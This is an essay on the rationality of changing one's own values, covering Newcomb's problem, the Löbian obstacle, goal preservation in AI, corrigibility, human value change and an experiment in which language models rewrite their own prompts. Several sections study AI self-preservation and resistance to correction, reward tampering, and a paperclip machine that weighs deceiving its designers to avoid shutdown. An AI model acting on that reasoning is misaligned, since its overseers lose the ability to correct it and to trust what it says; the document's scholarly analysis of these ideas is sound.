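Gauthier came to think that the agent could rationally drink the toxin, because adopting the plan and carrying it out leaves her much better off than never adopting it. It does leave her better off, but tomorrow afternoon she will be choosing between being rich and ill and being rich and well. Kavka's view better explains why the offer is so hard to accept. If the rules allowed a pill that would make her want to drink the toxin, she would have an excellent reason to take it tonight. By her present standard, it can therefore be better to become someone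 who will drink, even though she can't become that person by deciding to.

### Changing one's rule before a prediction

Newcomb's problem shows how much the timing of a change can matter. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

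Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. When the player chooses, nothing she does can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether the million is there or not, so the theory recommends taking both.

Suppose, however, that she hears about the game on Monday, the predictor examines her on Tuesday, and she chooses on Wednesday. On Monday she can still change the rule she will choose by, and the predictor will respond to whichever rule it finds. She can work out what each rule would earn on average:

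- If she becomes a one-boxer, she has a 99 per cent chance of $1 million. This is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- If she remains a two-boxer, she has a 99 per cent chance of $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of $1,001,000. This is worth $990 + $10,010 = $11,000.

Changing her rule on Monday would raise her expected payoff by $979,000, so causal decision theory itself recommends the change. On Wednesday the theory no longer recommends it. If *q* is the probability that the million is in the box, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. A causal decision theorist who first thought of changing her rule on Wednesday would therefore lose $1,000 by changing it.

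According to causal decision theory, the best rule for her to adopt on Monday depends on when each predictor examines her. Suppose another predictor examined her last year and has already filled its boxes. Nothing she does on Monday can affect that prediction, so the best rule would have her take both boxes from that predictor and one box from the predictor who examines her on Tuesday, even if the two games look identical on Wednesday.

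It is also not enough for her to promise herself on Monday that she will take one box. She must still be reasoning by the new rule on Wednesday, because under the old rule she would see no point in keeping her promise, and a good predictor would have foreseen this.

Critics regard this as a defect in causal decision theory, since a rational person who accepted it would give it up as soon as she could foresee such games. Their objection resembles Lewis's argument that nobody can stably trust a method that rates a rival higher. Yet Lewis could consistently defend taking both boxes, because the two cases differ. The magazine in his example rates a competitor as better at what its readers want from it, but causal decision theory never rates taking one box on Wednesday as the better act. It recommends becoming a one-boxer only because the predictor rewards people for being one, much as the robber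 leaves people alone for being insane.

The disagreement is partly about what a theory of rational choice should evaluate. If it should evaluate acts one at a time, causal decision theory can recommend its own replacement in some situations without being false. If it should identify the best rule for an agent to have, a theory that recommends a different rule has failed.

### Machines that demand proof

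The player on Monday changes her rule because she expects to gain on average. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite itself only if it could prove that it would gain from the change. He called it a *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a machine whose program has one part that deals with its surroundings and another that searches for a replacement program, together with a proof that the replacement would better achieve the machine's goal. If the goal is to find a short route through many cities before a deadline, the machine might find a faster search method and prove that switching to it would produce a better result than carrying on. Carrying on includes looking for other replacements, so the machine does not switch if it would do better to wait. It can replace any part of itself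 in this way, including the part that searches for proofs, but it must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for agents of this kind. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the act is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that also acts only on proofs in *T*. The agent cannot check all of its successor's acts in advance, because the successor is meant to find proofs that the agent has not found. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any act provably safe in *T* is actually safe.

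A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If *T* can prove the statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P*. The theorem holds for any consistent system that can express enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Suppose *T* proves that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
2. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent, in *T*, to "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true".
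3. *T* can show that if *L* is provable, then *P* is provable too. A proof of *L* gives a proof of "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true", and *T* can also check that *L* is provable.
4. From steps 1 and 3, *T* proves that if *L* is provable, then *P* is true.
5. This is just what *L* states, so *T* proves *L*.
6. *T* can now verify that *L* is provable, so by step 4 it proves *P*.

The agent can therefore trust *T* about a particular act only if *T* already proves that the act is safe. If *T* could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including false ones. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The successor may still be safe, and *T* may be perfectly reliable, but the agent cannot prove *T*'s reliability by the standard it requires.

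### Partial solutions

An agent can certify a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. For example, an agent that uses a basic system plus the assumption that the basic system is reliable can vouch for a successor that uses only the basic system. Adding ten such assumptions, one on top of another, would allow ten generations of successors, but each could prove less than the one before, and the last could not certify another.

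*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then has to judge only whether a particular act has been licensed, without having to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. The restriction makes the problem manageable, but it leaves part of the old agent permanently in charge. The paper finds the problem much harder if the successor is free to act.

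Another option is to give up the demand for proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses *heuristic estimators*, which would estimate how likely a mathematical claim is from arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator would trust itself if it changed its estimate on learning that a good argument for a claim exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, because the estimator can revise its estimates later. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics can prove that any given finite set of those axioms is consistent. An estimator could take this as a reason to think that all of them together are consistent, and give up that estimate if someone found a contradiction. The paper presents this kind of self-trust as plausible but does not show that an estimator can have it.

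*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Many models of agents in philosophy, computer science and game theory use standard logics of knowledge and belief. The paper shows that several of these logics become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences that refer to themselves, as *L* does. Löb's theorem depends on three conditions. Roughly, the agent believes what follows from her beliefs, believes that she has the beliefs she has, and believes everything the logic can prove. The paper offers two logics that avoid the obstacle while still giving a reasonable picture of human knowledge and belief. They can describe a reflective agent without contradiction, but they don't provide a method for certifying a successor that can do everything its predecessor could.

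Proof would not remove all the risk. To prove that a new program will do well in the world, a machine has to assume how likely different environments are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that, because these assumptions are arbitrary, such proofs are no more reliable about the environment than statistical calculations. An agent that accepts good evidence instead of proof can approve a successor that reasons as it does, although it may sometimes approve a bad one. People have always had to rely on such evidence to change their standards. The debater, for example, can try her stricter rule for a few months on questions whose answers she can look up, and return to the old one if she makes more mistakes.

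## Whether a rational agent would preserve its own values

An agent that can vouch for how its successor reasons must still decide what it wants the successor to care about. The debater faces a version of this decision, because her training this year will affect what she values next year. If she judges the possible results by her current values, and winning still matters most to her, she will think badly of any future in which she no longer minds losing, and so will have a reason not to start the training. Some AI researchers have argued that nearly every rational agent has this kind of reason to keep its values as they are.

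### The argument for goal preservation

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, explains why a system would need one. A program that plays only chess can have a simple goal, but if it also plays checkers, it has to decide how much each game matters.

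The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has a final goal, and what happens later will affect how well the world meets it.
2. The agent is more likely to work for this goal later if it still has the goal then.
3. So keeping the goal usually makes success more likely.
4. So the agent has a reason now to prevent changes to the goal.

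The argument covers only final goals. An agent will often change its instrumental goals as it learns more, just as a debater who wants to win will drop a line of argument that isn't working.

*Preference stability* illustrates the argument with Mahatma Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that taking it would lead him to commit murder, so he refuses. He may also know that he would be content with his new desires, but this doesn't tempt him, because he judges the murders by his current values.

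Gandhi's refusal may seem obviously right only because murder is wrong. If he believes it is wrong, he has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on what he wants now or later. Bostrom's argument cannot rely on such reasons, since he thinks almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A better test is a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so it too should refuse to change. By the same reasoning, a committed murderer should refuse a pill that would make him gentle.

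Bostrom thinks that keeping its goal can matter more to a software agent than staying alive. Such an agent could copy itself or move to another computer, and losing one copy would do the goal little harm if others kept pursuing it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system with copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

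### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tested the argument mathematically. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any change it likes. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the total, giving less weight to later steps.

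This leaves open which utility function the agent uses to score the later steps, since it may have a different one by then. It also leaves open whether the agent foresees that a new utility function would change how it acts. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these respects.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Suppose its designers want it to play chess and reward it for winning, but a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, the command earns it 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No game of chess could earn more, so typing the command is optimal by the agent's own measure. The agent then loses interest in chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and people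 may find it hard to stop.

An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but it expects to carry on with its present plan whatever it does to itself, so it sees no difference between typing the command and leaving it alone. It could damage itself by accident, like a debater who takes a sedative before a final because she assumes that nothing she swallows could affect how she speaks.

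A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present function, but it correctly predicts that its later selves will act on whatever functions they have at the time. It can see that a later self with a permanently perfect score would have no reason to look for good moves and so would lose more games. Because the agent now cares about winning, it does not type the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent chooses its first action optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent were about to adopt a new policy for choosing actions that would do worse, by the original function, in some situation that might come up next. Keeping the old policy would do better in that situation and at least as well in every other. The old policy therefore has higher expected utility,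 so an agent that chooses optimally will not make the change. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster, as a Gödel machine would. The theorem covers only situations the agent can reach, so a later version might be disposed to act badly in circumstances that never arise.

Foresight alone does not produce this result. Everitt and colleagues point out that a hedonistic agent would still type the command if it correctly predicted how the change would affect its later actions. It would foresee the lost games but score them by a function that gives every game the maximum score. The realistic agent refuses because it scores those games by its current function. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by its original function. Their theorem therefore specifies precisely which agents preserve their goals, but it does not show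 that a rational agent has to be one of them.

### Two days of paperclips

In a smaller example, a machine makes 10 paperclips a day and will run for two days. Tonight it can switch to a different goal. If it does, it will make no paperclips tomorrow but will produce 100 units of whatever it then values.

| How the machine scores the two days | Keep the goal | Switch tonight | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
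| By its present goal, foreseeing what the switch would do | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keeps the goal |
| By whichever goal it has each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 100 = 110 | Switches |
| By its present goal, assuming it will make paperclips anyway | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Either |
| By today's output alone | 10 | 10 | Either |

The first three rows correspond to the realistic, hedonistic and ignorant agents. The machine in the last row is short-sighted. It may know exactly what the switch would do, but it gives no weight to what happens later.

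Only the machine in the third row has a false belief. The other three agree about what will happen and still choose differently, so no further fact about paperclips could settle which of them is right. The figure of 110 also depends on adding paperclips to units of something else as if they were worth the same. Neither the machine's present goal nor the new one gives it a reason to accept that exchange rate.

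### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, at least in the sense that Omohundro and Bostrom need for their arguments. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. An argument that applies to agents with any ends at all can rely only on means-rationality. Their central claim is that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

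In one example from Southan and colleagues, which a critic has simplified, a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She works towards the goal on the first day by painting all day, but she does not press the button. On the second day she does no painting, but by then she no longer wants to paint the wall. They conclude that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

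The critic replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she can see that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting one. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that means-rationality normally forbids people from ensuring now that they will lack the means they need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian fails to achieve her goal because she abandons it, the failure comes only after the goal has stopped being hers.

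This reply seems to confuse failing to reach a goal with failing to take the means to it. A woman who intends to catch a flight tomorrow, but refuses to buy the ticket she knows she needs, is incoherent before the plane leaves. Marian is in the same position on the first afternoon. She intends to finish the wall and believes that she will finish only if she now intends to press the button, but she does not intend to press it. That combination violates means-end coherence, so the critic is right about her.

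The timing argument does better if Marian gives up the goal that afternoon. Then she never intends to finish the wall and refuses the means at the same time. Means-end coherence allows people to drop an end instead of taking the means to it, even without a good reason. Some other standard might still count against her. On a desire-based theory of reasons, if she most wants a blue wall, she has a reason to keep wanting it until it is finished. But she can ignore that reason without being incoherent.

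Whether a person has reason to preserve a goal also depends on whether she wants it fulfilled even if she stops having it. Southan and colleagues describe Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. If her goal was never to refuse cake when offered it, then her refusal on Tuesday went against the goal she had on Monday. If she wanted cake only on days when she would still want it, her refusal was consistent with that goal. Parfit noticed that many desires are conditional in this way. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if she still feels like it then. Such a desire gives her no reason to protect it. Gandhi's wish that nobody be murdered is different, because he wants nobody to be murdered even if he stops caring.

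### What an agent will do

Southan and colleagues claim only that giving up a goal breaks no rule of means-rationality. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that machines will abandon their goals. Omohundro and Bostrom, by contrast, are mainly trying to predict behaviour. Bostrom says he focuses on skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning because this is what matters for working out what a system would do, whether or not philosophers would call the system fully rational.

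The timing argument matters less for this purpose than it first appears to. A chess program looks for moves that lead to checkmate because its programmers wrote it that way, and it would still do so if philosophers proved that nobody is required to try to win. Similarly, a machine that always takes the action that scores highest by its present goal will not switch goals, even if switching would not be irrational.

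The prediction depends on the assumption that real agents work like this. There is some reason to expect that useful machines would. To finish a two-day job, a machine must take tomorrow's results into account today and must not reward itself for choosing an easier job, so it can be neither short-sighted nor hedonistic. But a machine could be useful without scoring its whole future by one fixed function, and a trained system may have no such function. Experiments are needed to determine how closely present systems resemble a realistic agent.

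*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies another gap. Agents usually have several goals, and an action that helps with one may hinder others. We therefore cannot infer that an agent will take the action unless we know what its goals are and how much each one matters. The paper makes this point about the claim that advanced AI would resist being switched off, but the point applies equally to goal preservation.

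Suppose the paperclip machine also values letting its designers correct it, and gives a correction the same weight as 15 paperclips. If it blocks tonight's change, it scores 20. If it accepts, it scores 25, with 10 for today's paperclips and 15 for the correction. The machine therefore lets the designers go ahead, even though it still judges the future by its present goals and has a strong reason to protect its interest in paperclips. If it valued a correction at only 5 paperclips, accepting would score 15, and it would resist.

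Bostrom is fairly cautious, claiming that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue goals of this kind. He warns that Omohundro's word "drive" may mislead people into imagining something like hunger. He notes that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, although doing so helps them with many different aims.

### When changing a value serves it

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, in which an agent's present values favour replacing those values. The simplest arise because other agents can respond to what an agent values. In Bostrom's example, an agent's potential partners do not trust it to keep its side of a bargain, so it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify the change. Self-Aware Systems suggests that criminal systems might agree to add respect for the law to their utility functions to avoid imprisonment.

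The economist James Miller and colleagues develop this idea in a story about a machine that wants paperclips. To avoid being switched off, it gives itself a goal its programmers find less alarming. The programmers probably suspect that it is only pretending, so it rewrites its code to make its goals easier for them to read. Later it worries about blackmail, since anyone who could credibly threaten to destroy many paperclips could make it do what they wanted. Like Schelling's man with the safe, it protects what it cares about by changing itself so that threats won't work. It makes itself hate giving in to blackmail more than almost anything, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know.

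Eventually the machine becomes powerful enough to turn everybody into paperclips. Doing so would have served its original goal, but the machine really has changed and no longer wants to. Deceiving the programmers and waiting would have served that goal better, but the machine changed because it could not count on fooling them.

Suppose the designers will switch the paperclip machine off tonight unless it adopts a new goal, and that with the new goal it would make only 4 paperclips tomorrow. It makes 10 today either way, so keeping the old goal yields 10 in total and changing it yields 14. A realistic machine would therefore change its goal. If it could safely deceive the designers by only pretending to change, it would make 20.

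These cases are consistent with the theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved, because they break one of its assumptions. The theorem assumes that what the agent observes can depend on what it does in the world but not on how it has modified itself, so nobody can look at the agent's goals and treat it differently because of them. This is reasonable for a machine playing chess through a text interface, but much less so for a machine that has to bargain with people who can read its code, or for a debater whose friends can usually tell whether she is listening.

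Bostrom's other exceptions involve the agent alone. An agent with a complicated goal might save memory by deleting a part that is very unlikely to make a difference. It might discover that the world does not contain the kinds of things its goal refers to, and have to restate the goal in other terms. Or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

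An exception of this last kind could apply to the debater. If she wants, for its own sake, to be someone who loves truth, then her present values include a reason to weaken her love of winning. Whether she acts on it depends on how much she values each. Bostrom suggests a similar explanation for someone who does not particularly like children now but decides to have a child and expects to love it. She may value becoming a person who cares about somebody like that, or value a kind of life that requires this change.

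In all these exceptions, the agent has a complete set of preferences and uses it to approve the change, so the new value is good by the standard of the old ones. This is the first half of the dilemma that Callard took from Strawson. The model does not cover Callard's aspirant, who expects to learn that some of her present preferences are mistaken.

Bostrom says that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. A person in that position has no finished utility function to preserve, so she would be unwise to commit permanently to her first guess, just as she would be to stop gathering evidence about a tax's effects.

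### Giving other selves a say

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a different decision rule for people who expect their values to change, including those who face the choices that Paul describes. He argues that they should judge their options by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves, not by their present values alone. The average includes the values of the future selves that each option would produce.

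Suppose the paperclip machine gives its present self a weight of *w* and tomorrow's self a weight of 1 − *w*. If it keeps its goal, both selves score the two days at 20, so the weighted average is 20. If it switches, its present self scores them at 10 and tomorrow's self at 100, so the average is 10*w* + 100(1 − *w*), or 100 − 90*w*. This is more than 20 when *w* is below eight ninths, so in that case the machine should switch.

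This calculation again treats a unit of the new goal as equal to a paperclip. If ten of the new units were worth one paperclip, tomorrow's self would score the switch at 10. The average would then be 10 whatever the weights, and the machine should keep its goal. So to use Pettigrew's method, an agent needs a common scale for its different selves' values, as well as weights. Such a scale is hard to find for the same reason it is hard to compare how much two people want different things.

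The method is attractive for human beings because giving past and future selves some weight makes a person less likely to keep abandoning what she starts. Someone who consults only her present values may spend a year on medical school, drop it for law, and then drop law for music, with each of her selves thinking the others wasted their time. Pettigrew thinks past selves can have a claim on a person if she now benefits from their sacrifices. The debater might owe something to her student self, who gave up weekends to practise, even if she no longer wants what she wanted then.

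Gandhi's pill is a harder case because the killer he would become might be extremely pleased with his murders. If Gandhi gave that self enough weight, the average would favour taking the pill. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom in setting the weights, so Gandhi can give the killer little or none. But if he does so because what the killer wants appals him, he is using his present values to decide which selves count. If he has to set the weights without regard to what the selves value, he may end up counting the killer's pleasure in favour of murder. A middle position seems possible, such as giving more weight to selves who would come to their values by learning than to selves who would get them from a pill. But he would then need a way to tell learning from mere change, which averaging cannot provide.

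### Goals that accept updates

Everitt and colleagues point out that goal preservation can be a problem for the people who build machines. If designers make a mistake in a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want may also modify itself to stop learning, because any later change would be a loss by its current utility function. It may also stop exploring its surroundings if exploration lowers its expected utility.

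One way around the problem of learning is to give an agent a fixed goal whose details it has to learn. A machine could aim to do whatever people turn out to want, and treat what they say and do as evidence. New evidence would then change its beliefs about how to achieve its aim, and it would have no reason to avoid such changes. The debater could think of herself similarly if she cares most deeply about whatever is really worth caring about. Giving up winning as a goal would then be a change of belief. She would still have a final value to protect, and she could still be wrong about what counts as evidence that something is worth caring about.

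Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a different approach that does not require the machine to be uncertain. Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. The paper describes a way to make an ordinary goal corrigible without making the agent worse at its task. The agent first predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent the update without losing any reward by doing so. If it then accepts the update, it receives the predicted amount.

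Suppose that blocking tonight's update would take the paperclip machine as much work as making one paperclip. The machine predicts that it would score 20 if blocking took no work. It scores 19 if it actually blocks the update, and it receives the predicted 20 if it accepts. It therefore accepts, although it will make no paperclips tomorrow.

This works only if the machine's goal is the reward it receives at the time of choosing. If its goal were tomorrow's paperclips, the extra reward would give it no reason to act, because the reward does not make any paperclips. Hudson therefore designs the machine to pursue only immediate reward. It can still plan, because that reward is a prediction about the long run. In two experiments in simple grid worlds, agents learned goals of this kind and behaved as intended. Hudson also describes a version that extends to any new agents the machine builds, and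 one that stops it from deliberately changing its own goals. The experiments are small, and they do not show that training could give a much more capable system exactly this goal rather than a similar one.

A corrigible agent accepts a new goal without having to see anything good in it. If Gandhi's wish to prevent murder were corrigible in Hudson's sense, he would have no incentive to refuse the pill from the people entitled to update him. Such an agent's safety depends on who those people are and how well they choose. The debater, by contrast, wants her friends' objections to change her if they are good, but not otherwise.

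## What happens when people and language models revise their own values

It is hard to measure whether a good objection has changed what somebody values. Psychologists have instead measured how much people's values change over the years and tested whether people can change themselves on purpose. In 2026, researchers let language models rewrite the instructions for their own behavior.

### How much adults' values change

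Much of the research on people uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which include security, power, achievement and benevolence. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict opposite each other. For example, openness to change is opposite conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated nine of these values in seven waves. The researchers ranked each person's values by importance in the first and last years and correlated the two rankings. A score of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The average score was 0.61 overall, 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for the youngest generation. A quarter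 of all participants scored below 0.47.

The researchers also measured how far participants kept their positions relative to one another. The correlation between how they ranked on valuing power in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.38, and the average for all nine values was 0.44. But the average correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53. If values had been changing steadily, the correlation would have fallen much further over twelve years than over one. A good part of the apparent change therefore probably comes from passing moods or an imprecise questionnaire.

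Some change was real, though, mostly in the youngest generation, who came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, studied two German panels, one of highly educated peace activists and one representative of the population. They similarly found that values kept developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

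These studies show that people's values can change after childhood, but not that people chose the changes. Schwartz lists war, economic crisis, physical decline, marriage, parenthood and retirement among the possible causes. A woman who cares more about security at 35 than she did at 23 may have thought hard about what matters, or she may have had a baby and taken on a mortgage. Her ratings would look the same either way, so researchers can't tell from them whether she is one of Callard's aspirants or someone whose values changed without her trying to change them.

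### Changing on purpose

The controlled trials of deliberate change concern personality traits, which are lasting tendencies in how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Traits are not final values, because someone may want to become better organised only to meet the requirements of her job.

*Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* describes a trial in which 1,523 adults each chose a trait to strengthen or weaken with a smartphone app called PEACH. For three months, a chatbot contacted them twice a day with tasks, feedback and encouragement. About a quarter wanted fewer negative emotions, another quarter wanted to be more conscientious, and almost as many wanted to be more extraverted. People who received the coaching reported larger changes in their chosen trait than the comparison group did. The researchers measured the traits again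 three months after the coaching ended.

The comparison group in such a trial usually goes uncoached for only a short time. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* describes a plan to randomly assign some participants to wait four weeks before starting the same programme. This allows a fair comparison during the wait. Once everybody has started, no uncoached group remains, so a later follow-up cannot show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

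*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a much smaller trial that combined an app with coaching calls. Sixty adults began it, some with multiple sclerosis and others in good health, and 44 completed the assessment 12 weeks later. Conscientiousness rose by 0.93 standard deviations among those who received the coaching, a large change by psychologists' standards, and did not change in the group that had to wait. But more than a quarter of the participants had left by then, and small trials often produce exaggerated estimates. Participants also rated themselves, and people who have spent three months trying to become more conscientious may report the improvement they hope to see.

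Even so, the trials support the view that people can change lasting habits indirectly, through practice. They fit Stanovich's picture of someone who dislikes one of her own tendencies and works on it. Users of the conscientiousness app identified their values and then set goals, so they were changing their habits to serve values they already had. The trials are therefore some evidence that the debater could lose her habit of instant rebuttal if she wanted to, but much weaker evidence that she could stop loving victory.

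Traits also change when nobody is trying to change them. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites an analysis of 207 studies of clinical treatments for mental health problems, in which researchers measured personality over an average of 24 weeks. Patients became markedly less neurotic, meaning less prone to worry and distress, and somewhat more extraverted. Most of this happened in the first few weeks. These changes were side effects of the treatments. Intending to change one's personality is therefore not necessary, and may help mainly by getting a person to start practising and keep going.

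McGeer would expect people to need help from others, and everyone who changed in the coaching trials had help. In the PEACH trial the help came from a chatbot, so perhaps the helper need not be a person. But the comparison groups were waiting for coaching rather than trying to change by themselves, so the trials cannot show whether people who tried equally hard alone would have done as well.

### Predicting what one will care about

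People who plan to change their values, or to keep them, have to guess what they will care about later. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* describes one way to study such guesses. Participants rated how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them today. They were then randomly assigned to rate either how important each had been ten years ago or how important it would be in ten years. If people report more change over the past decade than they predict for the next, they may be underestimating how much they will change. They may also be misremembering how much they have changed, or people's values may change more slowly as they age. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same people again ten years later.

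In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought the five main personality traits changed less than nearly everything else on the list, including health and self-esteem. The researchers then analysed eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, and found that average changes in the five traits were about as large as those in life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often larger.

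This study concerned traits, and people in general, so it does not show that anyone was wrong about her own future values. If people make the same mistake about values, L. A. Paul's problem extends beyond dramatic choices such as parenthood. A student choosing a career would also be choosing for a future self whose priorities she has misjudged. The theoretical case for goal preservation assumes an agent that foresees how it might change. A person who expects to have the same values at 50 as at 20 has no reason to protect them, and so resembles the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues described.

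### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A language model's behavior depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the text it receives. Developers usually start that text with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts without changing their weights.

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new prompt and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either saved the draft and began another round or declared that no further change would help. In some runs the model had no assigned goal. In others, Stroganov asked it to make itself happier, or to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. There were three runs for each combination of model and instruction, 54 in total, and all but one had a limit of 20 rounds.

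Whether a run stopped early depended more on the model than on the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in every run, usually after a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in one run of nine, and it still had not stopped in another run that Stroganov let continue to round 101. The instruction mattered for some models. GPT-5.1 always stopped when it was given no goal and never when it was told to become happier.

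Stroganov also tested whether the changes made in the self-improvement runs had improved anything. He took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and another under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times.

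| Model | Runs that stopped, of 9 | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its prompt with no detectable effect on its answers. In one round it replaced words such as "Adaptive" and "Innovative" with "Dynamic" and "Pioneering" and described the result as a remarkable evolution. GPT-5.1's rewrites made its answers worse more often than better, as judged under its earlier prompt. It could detect the decline when it saw the answers side by side, but during its self-improvement runs it tested two versions of its prompt on the same question only once. An agent may fail to preserve what it values simply because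 it never checks the effects of its changes.

The Claude models probably had little to gain from continuing to revise their prompts. Most of their successes came from the first prompt they wrote. Of their six later changes, two made the answers better, two made them worse, and two made no reliable difference. Across the five models tested, the first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Each model judged its own answers, so these results show whether a model could tell its answers apart, not whether people would find them better.

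Every model used words for honesty, clarity and curiosity in most of its runs, generally from the first saved prompt onwards. GPT-4o was still using these words after a hundred rounds. The models added and dropped other words along the way. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished one run with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt does not mention helpfulness, but a model that has already learned to be helpful may not need the reminder, and including the word "honesty" in a prompt does not make a model honest.

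The simpler explanation for these recurring values is that companies train their models to be similar kinds of assistant, though a constitutivist might hope that they are standards no agent can give up. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more closely than any other model's answers, which suggests that the values came largely from the weights. The same trained system wrote each new prompt and decided whether to keep it. That system stayed fixed, like the part of the code that some proposed self-rewriting machines would keep off limits.

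The persistence of these words is also weak evidence for goal preservation, because nothing in the experiment gave a model a reason to abandon honesty. A better test would be to offer a model a change that conflicts with something it values, as in the Gandhi's pill example, and see whether it refuses.

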